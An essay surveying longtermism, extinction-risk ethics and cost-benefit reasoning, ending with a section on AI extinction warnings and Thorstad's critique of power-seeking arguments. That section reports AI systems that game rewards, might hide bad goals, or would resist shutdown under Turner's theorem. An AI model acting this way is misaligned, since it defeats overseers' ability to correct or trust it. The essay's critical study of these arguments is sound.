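Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best for the far future. They reason that the future may contain vastly more people than the present and that some actions, including preventing extinction, could affect nearly all of them, so an option that helps only the present is unlikely to do as much good.

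That is a claim about value, and a person might accept it but deny having any duty to act on it. Thorstad quotes the further argument that Greaves and MacAskill give:

1. If the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids the action, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, people ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.
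3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option close to the best.

Greaves and MacAskill deny that the expected-value case has to involve fanaticism. Driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a seat belt. They think it reasonable to estimate at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI, which is at least ten times the driver's risk.

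The reply works better for governments than for individuals. On the same estimate, a donor who gives $100 has about one chance in a trillion of preventing the catastrophe, which is below Borel's threshold, though well above Monton's. Thorstad adds that other uncertainties lower the probability further, because they multiply. If the time of perils hypothesis and the relevant moral theory each have a 1 per cent chance of being true, the $1 billion has one chance in a billion of securing the enormous benefit. He says longtermists can't keep answering objections by falling back on a small probability of being right, because every such answer shrinks the large number they started with. A dozen independent 1 per cent probabilities would divide it by 10^24.

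But those factors reduce only the chance of gaining a very long future, not the chance of saving the people now alive. A government can therefore protect its citizens from a one-in-100,000 risk without holding any view about the next billion years.

### Effects nobody can foresee

Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can't know which actions are right because they can't predict most results. In one of Thorstad's examples, a motorist might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent, and it is also unclear whether that government would be good.

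Unknown effects may cancel out in the expected value when we have no more reason to expect good than harm. Greaves pointed out in 2016 that in many cases we have serious reasons to expect both good and bad long-term results, so we can't assume that they balance. Saving children from malaria, for example, may affect population growth, education and politics.

Longtermists reply that extinction has unusually clear long-term effects. Most effects of our actions may fade or become untraceable, but if humanity dies out, it stays extinct. If we know which measures reduce the risk of extinction and expect the future to be good, we don't need to predict the future in detail.

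Both conditions are demanding. The asteroid deflector could prevent an impact, but it could also be used as a weapon. If a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points. If the two chances are equal, the expected reduction is zero, however many lives are at stake. Thorstad adds that if researchers overlooked background risk and population decline for years, they have probably overlooked other things that matter. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it applies just as much to estimates used to support spending on the present.

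### Can small claims add up?

Aggregation means adding together benefits to different people. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, where he is receiving painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Many people think the rescuers should free him no matter how large the audience is, because no viewer would lose nearly as much as he suffers.

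Emma Curran used this sort of reasoning against longtermism in 2022. In the choice between programmes A and B that opened the discussion of expected value, A saves a million people for certain, while B lowers everyone's risk of dying in an extinction by one in 10,000. If each living person has 40 years left, B gives each of them about a day and a half of extra life in expectation, but A gives each person it saves the full 40 years. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time will choose A. Adding later generations doesn't change that, because each future person also receives only a small chance of benefiting.

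But comparing people's chances in this way can produce bad policy. Suppose a vaccine would protect a billion people from a one-in-100,000 risk of death, and the same money could rescue one trapped miner. Each person's chance of benefiting from the vaccine is tiny, but without it about 10,000 people will die. Most governments would rightly buy the vaccine.

An opponent of aggregation could respond by comparing people's actual losses instead of their chances. Each of the 10,000 who die without the vaccine loses as much as the miner. But the vaccine is almost certain to save thousands of people, while B, which aims to prevent extinction, probably saves nobody. A person can therefore choose the vaccine over the miner and still prefer A to B.

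### Discounting and "The Paradox of Doom"

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. They have good reasons to do this with money, because people can invest it and because extra money matters less to them if they become richer. Discounting lives is harder to justify. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Sidgwick held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, and many philosophers agree.

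Some defend a small discount on the grounds that people may care more about their own generation and their children's. But that reason doesn't support a steady annual rate. People living in 2,000 years and in 3,000 years are equally strangers to us, yet at a steady rate of even 1 per cent, the later group's lives would count for about 20,000 times less.

The chance that nobody will exist is a better reason to discount the future. A benefit planned for the year 2200 is worthless if humanity dies out in 2100. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, therefore discounted the future by 0.1 per cent a year, a rate it assumed rather than measured. That rate implies a chance of extinction within a century of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

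This kind of discounting is the same as Thorstad's background risk. With a 9.5 per cent risk in every century, the future is worth about 9.5 centuries. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, the rate should fall sharply once the danger has passed, so anyone who uses 0.1 per cent a year for ever has implicitly rejected it.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the risk of human extinction from the ordinary risk that each person will die. For each year that a benefit is delayed, a selfish person multiplies its value by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), where *M* is the chance of human extinction that year and *m* is the person's own chance of dying, because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. People who care equally about their descendants multiply it by only 1 − *M*, provided that births replace deaths, because if they die, a descendant will enjoy the benefit instead.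 They still account for extinction because it would leave no descendants.

Suppose *m* is 1 per cent and people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The table shows how much weight they give to a benefit 50 years away:

| Whose benefits count | Extinction risk 0.1% a year | Extinction risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only one's own | 58% | 37% |
| One's own and all descendants' equally | 95% | 61% |

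Growiec and Prettner also consider the viewpoint of a "selfish gene", which passes to only half of a person's children on average. The discount rate from this viewpoint lies between the other two if the population is constant.

In every version, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become less patient. Growiec and Prettner conclude that these people will be less willing to pay for anything with distant benefits, including measures against extinction, which makes extinction more likely still. They suggest this helps explain why governments spend so little on prevention. But they derive the effect from their equations and don't test whether people behave this way.

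Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk. The exception is large, because such measures are meant to reduce the risk. With a constant population and equal concern for descendants, humanity's expected future is 1/*M* years, where *M* is the annual risk. That is 100 years at a risk of 1 per cent and 500 years at 0.2 per cent. A treaty that permanently lowered the risk to 0.1 per cent would extend the expected future to 1,000 years in either case, a gain of 900 years for people facing the higher risk and 500 for those facing the lower one. People facing the higher risk therefore have more reason to sign, as long as they believe that the treaty will work and last.

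## How extinction stakes have been used to rank technological risks, 1992–2026

A government that spends money on humanity's survival still has to choose which dangers to address, and its choice depends on how it measures them. In the early 1990s, American scientists who wanted a search for dangerous asteroids mostly counted deaths per year.

### Asteroids at 3,000 deaths a year

Congress asked NASA how to speed up the discovery of asteroids that cross the Earth's path, and NASA brought together a group of scientists to study the question. Their 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, identified objects more than a kilometre wide as the greatest risk. It proposed a network of telescopes, named Spaceguard after an asteroid watch in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. At the existing rate of discovery, a nearly complete census of the large asteroids would have taken several centuries. The report estimated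 that the network could finish it in about 25 years.

The chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* gives a chance of very roughly 1 in 10,000 that an impact within our lifetime will destroy crops worldwide and possibly end civilisation. In the mid-1990s, Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro turned this kind of estimate into a yearly death toll. They assumed that a global impact disaster happens about once in 500,000 years and would kill 1.5 billion people, mostly through starvation and disease, for an average of 3,000 deaths a year. They called the figure very approximate but thought it good enough to compare with other risks, such as smoking.

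Sagan wrote in 1983 that extinction would prevent 500 trillion future lives. His calculation with Ostro assumes an impact that humanity survives, and it leaves those lives out. If one such impact in a hundred killed everybody, including them would raise the expected loss from 3,000 to ten million lives a year.

The smaller figure was enough to justify a search. Sagan and Ostro mention a survey costing $300 million in total. If it helped prevent only a tenth of the deaths expected over the next century, it would save 30,000 lives at $10,000 each, not counting the cost of deflection.

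In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years. It reached the goal two or three years late. By 2011, astronomers had found more than 900 of an estimated 980, and none of them was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. This finding lowered the estimated risk, although nobody had moved an asteroid. If the undiscovered tenth carry a tenth of the original risk, Sagan and Ostro's estimate of 3,000 deaths a year falls to 300. In their 2010 review, the National Academies still described the hazard in terms of lives and property.

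### The collider and 120 expected deaths

In 1999, the news covered a danger that physicists might create by starting Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Posner later assessed in a cost-benefit analysis. The physicist Frank Wilczek had discussed strangelets in *Scientific American* and called a disaster "not plausible", which prompted a surge of questions from journalists. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate.

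Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, could consume the Earth only if four conditions were met. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to carry a negative charge, which would attract atomic nuclei. The four physicists thought each condition unlikely.

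They also pointed out that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) noted in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so they might make a slow strangelet that survived.

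They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets produced this way would end up inside newly forming stars and might make them explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10^-19 per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 × 10^-9 a year and below 2 × 10^-8 over its ten-year life. Dar and his colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

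Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. At a yearly risk of 2 × 10^-9, a disaster within 500 million years would be more likely than not. His main objection was that nobody had multiplied the risk by what was at stake. About six billion people were alive, and 2 × 10^-8 of six billion is 120. The table adds the limits that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon's survival, and Kent's rough estimate of 10^17 future lives:

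| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths among the living | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions: 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 | 2 million |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit: 2 × 10^-8 | 120 | 2 billion |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions: 10^-5 | 60,000 | 1 trillion |

Kent thought the government clearly would not have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. People who are cautious about risk consider a small chance of a huge disaster at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths, so they should reject the gamble too. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who derived the limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

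The figure of 2 × 10^-8 is only an upper bound from the astronomical evidence, and the true risk may well be zero. Kent says so himself, so De Rújula's objection, which would hold if the figure were an estimate, doesn't answer his argument. Kent objects that several physicists had presented this evidence as sufficient reassurance without any help from theory, and the multiplication shows that it isn't sufficient.

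Kent also compared the limit with British policy on radioactive waste, which tried to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. That allows about 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year. For a disaster that kills six billion people, the same standard requires a risk below about 10^-15 a year, or below about 10^-22 if 10^17 future lives count equally. Kent accepted that such standards might prevent some experiments, but he thought cautious preliminary work could have greatly reduced the uncertainty about RHIC.

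Some people at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which allows an artificial extinction risk smaller than the natural one from asteroids, roughly 10^-9 a year. The limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10^-9, would narrowly fail even this test. Kent replied that a natural danger doesn't excuse adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone now alive will die within about 120 years.

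In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues had said that a limit of about one in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase, declined to say what limit would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical case instead. RHIC started up in 2000 without a catastrophe, but this is no evidence against Kent, whose argument also implied that survival was overwhelmingly likely.

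How far anyone should trust the theoretical case is a separate problem, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) takes up for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A safety argument may contain a mistake, so the probability of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the argument's own figure. Ord and his co-authors wrote that the loss of future generations "may well be the greatest" of the losses, but counting only the 6.5 billion people then alive is enough to make their case.

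### A different order of dangers

In 2002, Bostrom ranked dangers by how likely they were to end intelligent life, and put an engineered pathogen above both natural disease and asteroids. Ranking infectious diseases by annual deaths would put malaria and tuberculosis near the top and engineered pathogens near the bottom, since no one has shown that an engineered pathogen ever caused a pandemic, although investigators still disagree about whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

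One reason for ranking engineered pathogens above natural dangers is that humanity has a long record of surviving the natural ones, and no such record exists for engineered pathogens. Even if the natural risk of extinction were one in 1,000 per century, humanity would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long. Bostrom warns that this evidence may mislead, because nobody would be here to notice if the species had died out. The record may also understate today's risk from natural disease, because our ancestors had no air travel or large cities to spread it.

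The other reason is that a malicious person might design a pathogen that combines a long incubation period with high contagiousness and a high death rate. Researchers could also create a dangerous pathogen by mistake. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Nuclear war ranks lower when risks are compared by their threat to humanity's long-term potential rather than by expected deaths. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a chance of about 5 per cent over the next century. He gives an engineered pandemic about a 3 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the war killed five billion people and the pandemic killed all 8.2 billion, each would cause about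 250 million expected deaths, so someone counting only the living would treat them as equally serious. But Ord puts the chance that a nuclear war would destroy humanity's long-term potential at only 0.1 per cent, which makes the pandemic thirty times as serious by that measure.

### Ord's estimates and what has changed

Ord published these estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They cover all existential risk over the following hundred years, not just extinction.

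| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | His view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Not discussed |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Not discussed separately |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

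Toby Ord warned readers not to take his risk estimates as precise. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude".

The last column comes from *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk Ord gave in February 2024. He thought climate risk had fallen for two reasons. Better policy had reduced the danger by keeping emissions below the worst scenarios. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed, as with the asteroids, that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

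Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. Ord had kept his 2020 estimate low because he knew of no scientific account of how existing arsenals could cause extinction, and a large increase in those arsenals would weaken that reason. He weighed faster vaccine development against weak spending on pandemic preparation and the possibility that AI would help more people make pathogens. He gave no new figures but said none of his original ones had moved very far.

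More recent forecasts measure slightly different things. Shulman and Thornley cite 2025 figures from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that imply a 7.6 per cent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen will cause world population to fall by at least a tenth within five years. Metaculus also gave thermonuclear war before 2070 an 11 per cent chance. Another estimate they cite, 0.38 per cent a year for any nuclear war between the United States and Russia, comes to about 32 per cent over a century. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's 5 per cent unless most such wars would stop well short of full scale. Even the order of magnitude is therefore partly a matter of judgement for some of the largest dangers on the list.

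### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom thought that bans on profitable technologies would usually fail, but that people could influence which technologies came first. He used the term "differential technological development" for efforts to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and slower development of biological weapons.

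Suppose that many laboratories will be able to make a lethal virus from 2040, and that a vaccine against it will arrive in 2050. If the chance of misuse is 1 per cent in each of the ten years between, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. Delaying the ability to make the virus by three years and bringing the vaccine forward by five would leave two dangerous years and reduce the total risk to about 2 per cent, even though both technologies would still arrive.

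Ord's 2024 examples of this idea include metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a virus nobody has seen before, and cleaning indoor air with filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. Both work against natural and engineered pathogens, and Ord thinks neither helps an attacker.

Other cases are harder to sort. The mousepox researchers were working on pest control. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, and because people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. That advice is good only if superintelligence is safe enough when it arrives, and Ord's table ranks AI as the greatest danger.

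### Institutions and money

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020.

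A few donors supply much of the money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes, including global health and farm animals. A field that depends on a few donors is fragile. The FTX Future Fund committed about $160 million in 2022, then shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45 per cent of all funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction, and experts left the field when it withdrew.

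Spending doesn't follow Ord's ranking. Shulman and Thornley say the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the worst threats. They put spending to reduce catastrophic risks from AI below $100 million a year, based partly on an estimate for 2020.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more to prevent global catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of the risk from AI (10 per cent), engineered pandemics (3 per cent) and nuclear war (5 per cent) to get 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent over a century. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population,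 each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley list measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit the way American agencies value road safety, by how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. They deliberately use a low value for each life and a high discount rate.

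| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death (5/9 of 0.1 points) | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive, about 80% | $517 billion |

So the programme is worth its cost even to present-day Americans. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of its effect. The benefits are then more than twenty times the cost, assuming a 3 per cent discount rate and the government's usual value of $11.8 million a life.

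The weak step in their argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they defend as a low bar but don't calculate. On the cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they estimate. If the risk were twenty times smaller, the programme would have to remove two-thirds of it to break even. Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures would cost.

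Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to spend as much on preventing extinction as strong longtermism would justify. If extinction would prevent 10^16 lives, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves ten million lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, that is worth $70 trillion, more than twice the yearly output of the American economy. A government that spent that much would have to cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it. For the same reason, Shulman and Thornley advise against Matheny's method of counting future lives and then comparing the cost with that of health programmes.

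The biggest difference concerns what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods. A refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild might save humanity, but it fails the ordinary test because it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern, and they encourage longtermists to persuade citizens to be willing to pay more. Coleman and colleagues' surveys suggest that some of this concern already exists, though Americans asked to compare extinction risk with other issues ranked it below most of them.

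They also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because the best measures come first and each makes the next less useful. In their example, safer research and waste-water monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens. The first to be adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points, and the second only 0.25. But for someone who counts 10^16 future lives, removing 0.25 points still saves an expected 25 trillion of them. The argument from diminishing returns is therefore more likely to satisfy a voter than a strong longtermist, who has to rely instead on the fact that voters would refuse to pay for more.

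### Who decides what to risk

Kent had complained that Brookhaven let physicists decide for everybody what risk was acceptable. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre made a similar complaint about their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism that few people hold. They wanted to separate the study of extinction from that outlook and give the wider public a say in which risks to take.

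This criticism applies less to asteroids and pandemics, since people don't need transhumanist beliefs to want protection from them. But in 2002 Bostrom also classified a contented humanity that never becomes posthuman as an existential disaster, and most people have never agreed to that. A longtermist can reply that majorities also neglect people who have no vote, including everyone not yet born. That is a good reason to give future people some representation, but it doesn't establish that a small group of researchers should represent them.

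Cremer and Kemp also found the methods too narrow. A list of separate dangers, each with its own probability, can miss how one disaster weakens a society's defences against the next. Ord partly allows for this with what he calls risk factors, such as climate change, which may be unlikely to destroy humanity directly but could make a great war more likely. His table of causes doesn't show this indirect risk, so anyone who divides a budget according to the table will give climate change too little.

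In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They argued that visions of utopia and extinction draw attention away from people whom AI companies harm now, such as badly paid workers and the targets of biased systems. The small sums spent on catastrophic AI risk suggest that little money has been diverted from addressing these harms. But Bostrom's principle that unselfish effort is too scarce for less valuable projects implies that addressing them should usually wait. Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't imply this, because it values present lives by the same standard whatever threatens them.

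The most serious worry is that such large stakes could excuse almost anything. Bostrom's 2002 passage on pre-emptive attack supports this worry. He wrote that merely deciding to develop a sufficiently hazardous technology without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression" and would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. But he also wrote that persuasion had to come first, that the attack should be no larger than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

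Those limits don't protect against a false alarm like the one in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Suppose that bombing a foreign laboratory would kill 1,000 people and remove one chance in ten million that its work will end humanity. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the attack prevents 820 expected deaths and isn't worth it. Adding 10^16 later lives raises that to a billion, and the attack would still look worthwhile at any probability above one in ten trillion, which no intelligence service can tell from zero.

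A longtermist can answer that the attack might start a nuclear war, which could easily carry a greater risk of extinction than the one in ten million the attack removes. Greaves and MacAskill's argument also applies only where no serious moral constraint forbids the action, and killing 1,000 people would normally violate one. Both answers are sound, but the first relies on a frightened government to estimate the risks of its own attack honestly. The second relies on the constraint holding even when the stakes are extreme, and Bostrom had written that the prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty gives way in his extreme case.

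He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it would make rules easier to enforce. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he imagined everyone wearing a device that records them continuously, though he discussed the dangers of such a system and did not simply recommend it. His definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent global tyranny, which offers some protection, but it excludes temporary tyranny. In 2002, he wrote that a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. A rule that considers only existential catastrophe therefore gives no direct reason to avoid such a regime.

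## Artificial intelligence: extinction warnings and the claims of people now alive, 2014–2026

In 2020, Ord ranked AI as the greatest danger of the coming century. Bostrom had already made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have almost any goal. Most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. If its goal conflicted with human survival, people might never get a chance to correct the mistake.

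### What the warnings appeal to

Bostrom ended the book by saying that our main moral priorities were to reduce existential risk and to achieve "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment", meaning the resources our descendants could reach in space. His appeal was mainly to the future that could be lost. But he said he was speaking from "an impersonal and secular perspective", which left open what someone who counts only people now alive should conclude.

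Later warnings were meant for a wider audience, and few mention the distant future. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no reason why extinction would be bad, so people who care only about the deaths could sign it alongside people who care mostly about later generations.

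Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing facilities it needs and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the treaty they propose would have no time limit, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Everyone now alive might be dead by then, so they appear to have later generations in mind as well as present people.

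In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

In 2026, many of the people building AI were worried about control. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he predicted "a rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species" and warned that superhuman AI will do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervene quickly and sensibly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In July, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they complained that the world "lacks the technical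 and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted to make a later slowdown possible, and did not ask for an immediate pause. They wanted governments involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

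Extinction returned to the headlines in September, when Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. A 10 per cent chance that all 8.2 billion people die amounts to 820 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes another safety researcher, Paul Christiano, on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

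Machines could take control of the world without causing human extinction, perhaps even leaving people comfortable. That could still be an existential catastrophe, but only if it were permanent. Christiano's warning concerns later generations because it describes the loss of control as "irreversible". A loss that our grandchildren could undo would be a much smaller disaster.

### Is the probability overstated?

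Researchers' estimates vary widely. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups how likely various long-run outcomes would be if machines could do most human jobs. On average, respondents put the chance of "existential catastrophe" at 18 per cent. The figure was 24 per cent among people at a conference on human-level AI, but 8 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers. In a later survey of 2,778 researchers, cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but they can't establish whether the reasons for it are good.

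Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the reasons. He starts with an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which runs roughly as follows:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
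4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over humans.
5. They will end up taking power from all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on the third and fourth steps, which usually depend on instrumental convergence. Bostrom held that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

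People who accept that claim often point to AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One system was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for seeing few dry plants, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

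This shows that a language model can recognise a bad plan, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act with real power. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and a system with bad goals would have a reason to give the right answer. Olle Häggström says in *Full speed ahead!* that there is growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that present systems are becoming aware of their own situation, which would help them hide such goals.

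There is also a mathematical argument. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of model, an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. Being switched off leaves it in one state for ever, so most ways of assigning values to the states give it a reason to avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and each of the other seven states at 2 or less, so it prefers to shut down. If you shuffle the eight values at random, the 3 lands on shutdown only one time in eight.

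Thorstad answers that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. He values helping an old lady across the road and hates the idea of robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's theorem, most ways of assigning values would then favour going to Dreamland. If that is a good prediction, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it isn't, because an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, then counting options is weak evidence about whether agents will resist shutdown.

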